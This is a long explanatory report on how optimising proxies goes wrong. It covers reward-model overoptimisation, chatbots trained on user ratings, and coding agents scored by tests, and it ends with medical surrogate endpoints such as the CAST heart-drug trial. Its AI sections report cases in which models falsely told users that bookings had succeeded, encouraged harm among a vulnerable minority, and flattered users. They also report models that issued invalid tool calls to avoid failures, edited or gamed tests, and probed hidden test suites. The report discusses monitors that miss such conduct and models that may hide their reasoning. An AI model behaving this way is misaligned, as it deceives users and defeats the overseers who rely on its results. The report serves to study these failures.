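Ratings of ordinary replies may track usefulness quite well because people like useful answers. If only one reply in 1,000 is grossly flattering, flattery hardly affects the correlation, and a developer who checks the ratings against expert judgements will find them reliable. But training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. If flattery scores highest, the trained model can flatter users in every conversation, and the earlier check no longer applies.

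Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss four ways in which this can happen:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the target plus noise, so the highest-scoring replies are partly lucky. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, a reply that scores two points above average is only one point better on average.
- *Extremal*: the proxy works in the usual range but fails outside it. Longer replies may be better up to a point, and training may push their length far past that point.
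- *Causal*: the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative replies tend to be long, but padding a reply doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

In the bell-curve example, noise makes the results disappointing, but a higher score still means a better reply on average. Something else has to go wrong before further optimisation makes the replies worse.

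### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured when that happens. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large *reward model*, which scores each reply, in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of replies, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

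They tracked how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when both produce every reply with the same probability and grows as their replies diverge. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R(d) is the gain in true reward over the starting model, the results fitted two formulas:

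best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how much true reward the optimisation gains at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. Both come from fitting the data separately for each method.

For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and is zero at a distance of 5. Halving β would double both the best distance and the best gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall, so a developer who watches only the proxy won't notice the peak.

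Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the true reward at a given distance from that model.

The formulas also suggest that fresh feedback would help. If a developer collects new labels and retrains the proxy at k equally spaced points, the true reward under reinforcement learning should rise by β × d × log k. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × β × d, and 16 rounds twice that. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

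Later work found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far to optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

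√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so K should grow with log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which justifies twice the divergence but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M fitted well, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

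In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the labels came from the true reward, with at most random noise, so more labels brought the proxy closer to the target. More user ratings won't necessarily do the same. If people tend to prefer flattery, a model trained on a billion ratings will only learn that preference more precisely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this gap between what judges approve and what people want, and with GPT-4o, this gap seems to have mattered most.

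### Training on simulated ratings

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, as described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The chatbots gave therapy-like support, booked tickets, answered political questions, and advised users who were considering something harmful, such as trying smoking.

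In the booking task, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Yusuf Rossi was satisfied with his T-shirt order because of the same kind of false report, but in the booking task, training rewarded the chatbot for making it.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues had most users give sensible ratings and a minority reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Harm like this is easy to miss because it can change an average over all users by at most two percentage points, and a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none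 with these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data to the training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total, yet it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel given the weather.

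The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how many real people would do the same. They do show what training on such ratings can do to a chatbot, even when few users give them.

### Heart reactions from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried something similar on real users of the company's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to get hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts, which made it an excellent proxy by the usual standards.

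They then trained two new versions with the predicted hearts as an extra reward, next to rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and tested them on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. This is the causal version of Goodhart's law, because saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation go well. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

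However, the extra goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. At a weight of 0.3, about 21,000 more messages per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts per million messages, out of a total gain of 280. The chatbot's more cheerful tone probably accounts for much more. Removing the extra goodbyes would still leave a chatbot that was better at getting hearts than at helping users.

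The reward model was still right that the new versions would receive more hearts. The link between hearts and what users need was weaker. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't establish that winning more hearts makes the chatbot more useful to them.

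### Rewards from what users do

A developer can infer approval from users' behaviour instead of using rating buttons. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. In about five hours, the company can collect users' responses to the current version, turn them into rewards, update the model, run its usual tests and release the result. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these small gains.

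Whether an edit survives is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because a user who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. But Composer still learned to score well without doing the work. Cursor at first discarded training examples with an invalid *tool call* (a command such as a request to read a file), so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

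Both tricks exploited missing data, as a support agent would by ending difficult chats before the survey appears. Cursor's rapid cycle makes such tricks easier to correct and supplies fresh feedback, which is an advantage under Gao's formula. Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet, because a user who overlooks a bug will keep the edit and the model will be rewarded for it.

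### Rewards from checked facts

AI support agents can learn from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) used past replies by human staff to train an agent to answer questions about a company's referral programme. Copying those replies would have taught the agent to make things up, because about a quarter of the staff's factual claims lacked full support in the records available to it. A checking program split each reply into claims and kept only those it could verify.

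The core of the reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7 × c),

where p measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved supports its claims, and c is the share of the verified staff claims that its answer covers, adjusted for whether it addressed the customer's need. A fully supported answer that covers none of the staff's points earns 0.3, and one that covers all of them earns 1. Further terms reward looking things up and penalise broken rules and excessive length.

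The researchers also tried simpler rewards. When they rewarded coverage alone, the agent addressed the customer's need in 86.8% of cases, but a model judge flagged 76.7% of its answers for unsupported claims or similar faults. With p alone, the judge flagged 24.8% of answers, but the agent addressed the need in only 61.8% of cases. The final agent, trained with the full reward, addressed the need in 71.5% of cases, and the judge flagged 8.6% of its answers.

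In a live trial, the new system closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which is some evidence that the higher closure rate didn't simply come from more customers giving up. Expert reviewers found errors in 9.3% of the new system's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. The new system also had a better knowledge base and new tools, so the trial can't show how much the reward contributed.

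In an earlier trial, Stoianov and colleagues tested a version whose reward also encouraged answers that matched templates based on staff replies. A model judge, calibrated against human annotations, preferred this version's answers in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With real customers, however, this version closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, while the version without the template reward closed 84.4%. If the company had relied on the judge, it would have picked the agent that closed fewer conversations on its own.

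### Keeping user feedback useful

That result is a good reason to listen to users, who know things no offline test contains, such as what they were trying to do and whether the answer helped. Even in the GPT-4o episode, where the A/B test misled OpenAI, feedback from the wider release helped it recognise the problem within two days. Ratings are useful for finding failures even where they make a poor reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a person can read the conversation to find out what.

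A developer that trains on ratings should judge the result by a separate measure. Meta also measured helpfulness, so it could see how much was lost in gaining extra hearts and compare several weights before choosing one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, so that charm can't make up for a bad answer. Cursor's experience suggests that developers should decide in advance how to count attempts that produce no feedback, and watch for sudden changes in behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Reviewers also need to read real conversations from vulnerable groups to catch harm aimed at a few users, because general benchmarks may never trigger it.

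Collecting ratings later would expose false booking confirmations but may not help with flattery. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but if a company measures that by how often people return, it may reward a chatbot for making them dependent. According to The Decoder, the sycophantic version won its A/B test because users returned more often.

OpenAI's promise to let testers' concerns block a launch addresses its mistake most directly, but the promise will be hard to keep when every metric looks good and a tester can say only that something feels off. Testers will also sometimes be wrong. OpenAI could learn how much weight to give their objections by recording them before each release and checking later which were justified.

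## Selecting and training code on test results

Software can reward a coding agent without user feedback by running the agent's code and counting the tests it passes. Developers have a model write many programs and keep one that passes, and they also train models to write programs that pass. Selection is simpler because it doesn't change the model.

### Keeping the first program that passes

Let p be the chance that a program is correct, a the chance that a correct program passes the tests, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. The share of accepted programs that are correct is then

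pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a task is so hard that only 1% of a model's programs are correct. All the correct programs pass the tests, and so do 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones pass, so about 17% of the passing programs are correct.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make it likelier that something will pass, but the program that passes is no likelier to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct program after N attempts as

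C × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where C is the share of accepted programs that are correct and s = pa + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one program passes. On the hard task, this chance is 7.7% after ten attempts and 16.8% after 100, which is already the ceiling. With perfect tests it would be 63% after 100 attempts.

When tasks vary in difficulty, extra attempts also make the accepted programs worse on average. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, half of them as hard as the one above. On the other half, 50% of its programs are correct. The tests are the same throughout.

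| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with an accepted program | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 72.9 | 51.4 | 21.5 | 29% |
| 100 | 99.9 | 56.0 | 43.9 | 44% |

After ten attempts, the model has an accepted program for almost every easy task, so nearly all later passes come from hard tasks. Going from ten attempts to 100 adds 27 accepted programs, about 22 of them wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, ten attempts are better than 100. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is better than either.

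A program that passes only after many failures therefore deserves extra suspicion, because the task is probably hard. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical problems, estimates the chance that a first pass on attempt N is false as roughly (1 − p) × f × N. With f at 5% and p close to zero, that is about 50% on the tenth attempt. The estimate is crude, since it exceeds 100% after 20 attempts. But when human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found more false ones where the model had needed more attempts. Model judges underestimated how many were false.

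### Weak models and repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these effects on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They accepted programs that passed the original tests and then checked them with much more thorough ones. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

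A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong, which limits how much these models can gain from repeated attempts. If 90% of a strong model's first attempts are correct, but only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up however many attempts it makes. For this reason, some models in the study could not match GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The share of false accepts rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and they could not explain why. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, so the results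 may look better where the tests are good.

Iyengar's results on CodeContests, a collection of contest problems, support this. The tests there rarely accept wrong programs, and the success rate rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the budget per task grew 64-fold. Iyengar counts a wrong program as no worse than no program, so extra attempts can't lower the expected score. The results are therefore consistent with the finding that a few attempts are often best.

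Iyengar also reanalysed the HumanEval programs and found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the original tests more often, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to catch because their programs are nearly right. He presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. The findings can both be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model gets 10% of its programs right and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 85% right and 31% of its wrong ones pass, about 5% of its accepted programs are wrong.

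### Training on passes

If a developer rewarded every pass on the hard task, five out of six rewards would go to wrong programs. Training would then make similar programs more common, in the same way that it made chatbots flatter users. An agent that can read the tests can also pass without relying on luck, by writing code aimed at the tests instead of the task, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

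*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites two results suggesting that training can strengthen this behaviour. In one benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the rate at which agents exploited the evaluation from 0.6% to 13.9%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), training a model on examples of which 1% involved cheating was enough to cause severe reward hacking when the model was later rewarded for passing tests.

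*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes signs of this behaviour in the records of coding agents. Some agents shaped their code around the visible tests, and others reasoned about hidden tests or the grading software when deciding what to submit. In one case, an agent working on a date library adapted its logic to the settings that a visible test used. Such code may fail for users with other settings.

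### Tests that contradict the task

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent has solved a task or only satisfied its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by making the tests contradict the task. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a test might require it to reject 7. A correct function fails that test, so any pass means the agent departed from the specification.

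The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. One version of each task changes one expected result in the tests. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no ordinary program can pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the original human fix failed the altered tests. The agents could see and edit the tests, but the researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed.

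GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result. OpenAI's o3 passed 49% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer of the impossible tasks than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents passed more often when the original task was easy, so they weren't taking shortcuts only because the work was difficult.

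The 76% is harder to interpret than the 54%. SWE-bench's issues are often vague, so an agent may reasonably take a test as a clarification of what the user wants. Contest problems state their requirements precisely, which may help explain the much lower rate there. Two contradictory tests can't both clarify what the user wants, so the 54% is better evidence that agents put passing tests ahead of following the specification.

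The behaviour depended partly on the developer's instructions and on whether the agent had an acceptable way to give up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% under two looser prompts, one of which asked them to pass all the tests. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was flawed, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. Looser prompts had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, raising GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting agents end the task and ask for human help worked better there, cutting the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

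These rates don't show how often agents game tests on ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 145 contest problems with sound tests and found clear reward hacking in 0.7% to 2.1% of attempts. Nine other problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or were wrong, and the three agents gamed the tests on two, three and four of them. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast suggests that faulty tests can encourage agents to game them, as well as misgrade honest work.

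### Three scores for one model

Reward hacking can make a model's ability impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model exploited faults in the test environment or broke a task's rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

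| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of three estimates would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest equals nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

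Each rule relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, discarding those attempts also removes failures and makes the model look more capable, much as a support agent's ratings improve when dissatisfied customers skip the survey.

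Even the 11.3-hour figure may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Rerunning the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would be more informative than choosing among the three rules.

METR relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

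### Hidden tests

An agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks. This doesn't prove that the agents were more honest, since an agent is unlikely to guess the false result a test expects. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented agents from changing the tests, but agents could still write code that treated the tested cases specially.

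A developer can instead show the agent some tests and hide others. Zhao and colleagues did this in SpecBench, which has 30 tasks such as building a database or an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features as a user would. Almost every agent did very well on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely, and weaker models tended to have larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores.

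The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap that only one run in ten exceeded grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks had large gaps too.

Selecting code by its visible test score can lead to worse code. In one run, an agent asked to build a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, first produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version returned stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the later version because it used only the visible score to choose. In other runs, giving agents more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores.

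Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately and failed together. An honest programmer could make the same mistake, and the hidden tests may be harder. *Countdown-Code* also says that failing hidden tests isn't enough to prove reward hacking. In Gabor and colleagues' experiments, 14 programs passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking, three were partial solutions that happened to fit the visible tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

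All 14 programs failed to solve the problem in full or within the time limit, and a developer who only wants to know whether the code works doesn't need to know why. The reason matters when the developer wants to know whether training has taught an agent to game its tests.

Hidden tests can miss faults as well. Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, so the hidden tests missed much the same faults as the visible ones. Three partial solutions by Claude Code passed both sets. Hidden tests take little effort to run, and Gabor and colleagues suggest using them as a first filter before a review that takes more effort. But agents must not have access to them, and METR found GPT-5.6 Sol trying to extract information about a hidden test suite. A developer who keeps choosing new versions by their hidden scores is also optimising for those tests, even if no agent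 ever sees them.

### Stronger tests

Better tests raise the maximum accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. On the hard task from the start of this section, cutting the false-accept rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of accepted programs that are correct from 17% to 50%. If the stricter tests also rejected a fifth of the correct programs, the share would still be 45%. In either case, the developer would need more attempts to get a pass.

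Strictness does more harm when the agent has only one attempt. Iyengar examined patches that a coding agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified and a language model scored. Rejecting patches below a fixed score lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because this discarded some correct patches and the agent could not try again. A strict threshold became worthwhile with four or more attempts.

Language models can do much of the work of writing stronger tests. Yu and colleagues used these models to strengthen the tests for about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

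It is less clear that showing the agent stronger tests helps. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, without changing the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. The gap alone is also a poor measure of improvement, because harder visible tests can narrow it by lowering the visible score. A developer should check that the hidden score has risen.

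### Reading the transcripts

Unlike a test result, a transcript can show how an agent reached its answer. It can expose a shortcut that passes every test, or one the agent tried without success. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so developers use language models to flag suspicious ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on transcripts in which agents had passed impossible tasks, so every pass was a violation. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the violations on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet caught only 42–50% and Opus 57–65%. In one missed case, an agent justified following a faulty test by claiming that the code had to stay compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted this explanation, although the change contradicted the task. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

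Model judges did better in Gabor and colleagues' experiments, where the judges read only the problem and the finished program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. But the whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and short contest programs are easier to judge than changes to a large project.

False alarms add to the work of reviewing flagged attempts, especially when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite an earlier METR evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%) involved reward hacking. A model judge missed 16.7% of these cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest attempts. At those rates, 1,000 attempts would produce about 64 flags, of which only 19 would be genuine. A person would have to read all 64 to find those 19, and about four cases would still be missed.

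Reading a transcript also isn't enough to tell whether the finished code works. In one of Gabor and colleagues' runs, Google's Gemini altered the testing script, but its program was correct and passed the original tests too.

Monitoring will also become less useful if agents learn to hide what they are doing. METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If a later model is caught cheating much less often, its transcripts alone may not show whether it cheats less or hides it better. METR says checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't usually get before a release.

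## Heart-rhythm drugs: a proxy that predicted death but misjudged treatment

Medical researchers have been checking proxies for decades. A trial that waits to see who dies or recovers can take many years and thousands of patients, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, called a *surrogate endpoint*. In the 1980s, doctors treating heart-attack survivors relied on one such measure, the number of irregular heartbeats. Patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die, and several drugs suppressed the beats. When researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

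### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) sometimes contract too early. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* recounts that doctors feared these extra beats because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with such arrhythmias had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications.

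The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. Nobody had yet tested whether they reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. They had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs, and the researchers kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, so by the proxy, the drugs had already worked in every patient they went on to compare. By 30 March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people and randomly assigned 1,727 of them to a drug or a placebo.

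The trial's safety board reviewed the results on 11 April 1989 and was surprised by them, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide that month. The table combines figures from their *Preliminary report* (1989) with the final totals from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) and Fleming and DeMets.

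| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, 1989 report | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Patients, 1991 report | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

By the final count, there was about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug for an average of ten months. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Deaths from other heart conditions also rose, from five to 17. The researchers could not explain how the drugs had caused the harm.

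The trial of moricizine continued until August 1991. Its researchers stopped it after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with three of 660 who did not take it.

These results apply to a particular group of patients. The preliminary report left open whether other people would be harmed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the warning to heart conditions the trial didn't cover.

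A smaller trial shows how easily researchers can miss such harm when they focus on the proxy. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of lorcainide, another heart-rhythm drug, in 95 people with a suspected heart attack. In the sixth week, two of the 24 patients monitored on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. But by then nine of the 48 patients given lorcainide had died, compared with one of the 47 given the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic. They could record heartbeats only from patients who were still alive and in the study, so the drug's result may have looked better partly because the sickest patients had died.

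### How a good predictor can mislead

Fleming and DeMets argue that a surrogate has to predict the treatment's effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than predicting which patients will do badly. A surrogate can predict which patients will do badly without helping to cause the outcome. For example, extra heartbeats might be a sign of a badly damaged heart but not the cause of death, in which case a drug that suppressed them would not change the patient's risk of dying.

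That would explain why the drugs failed to save lives, but not why they caused deaths. To cause deaths, they must have affected survival in some other way. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects of this kind the most plausible explanation for most failed surrogates, although they admit they can only speculate about individual cases.

Cholesterol is another of their examples. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs, average cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Cholesterol was a reasonable guide to heart deaths in these trials, but not to deaths from other causes.

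A treatment can also help patients without improving the surrogate. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells swallow bacteria without killing them. Doctors hoped interferon-gamma would help the cells kill bacteria, and originally planned a trial just long enough to measure that. They extended the trial before it began, and found that interferon-gamma reduced serious infections by 70%. It had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria, so they would have rejected it after the shorter trial.

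### Prentice's criterion

An invented example shows how a treatment can improve a surrogate and still do harm. Suppose researchers give a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000:

| | Patients with many extra beats | Their death rate | Patients with few extra beats | Their death rate | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 500 | 10% | 500 | 2% | 60 |
| Drug | 100 | 20% | 900 | 8% | 92 |

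In both groups, patients with many extra beats die more often, so the surrogate is a good predictor of death. The drug cuts the number of patients with many extra beats from 500 to 100, but deaths rise from 60 to 92 because the drug makes patients with the same number of extra beats more likely to die. A researcher who knew only the placebo group's death rates would expect the drug to reduce deaths to 28 (10% of 100 plus 2% of 900).

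Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a criterion that rules this out. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must carry no further information about the outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, a simplified version is

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y). In the example, the first condition fails because patients with few extra beats have an 8% chance of dying with the drug and a 2% chance without it.

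*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses a graph to show that the criterion can fail even when the correlation within each group is perfect. Suppose each untreated patient's risk score equals the surrogate, while each treated patient's risk score is three times the surrogate. If treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 5, the average risk score rises from 10 to 15.

Prentice's criterion is hard to use because, to check it for a new drug, researchers need to know what happened to the patients who took it, which is the information the surrogate was meant to replace. Whether a surrogate meets the criterion also depends on which treatments they are comparing. Prentice suggested that smoking habits might be a suitable surrogate for comparing educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but not for a drug meant to prevent cancer in some other way. He was "somewhat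 pessimistic" about how often any surrogate would meet the criterion.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can even do harm when it acts only through the surrogate, and when improving the surrogate helps patients on average. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, illustrate it with hypothetical figures for a heart-rhythm drug and two types of patient that doctors can't tell apart:

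| | Share of patients | Rhythm under control, without drug → with drug | Survival, rhythm not controlled → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 30% | 98% → 79% | 0% → 98% |
| Second type | 70% | 2% → 99% | 98% → 99% |

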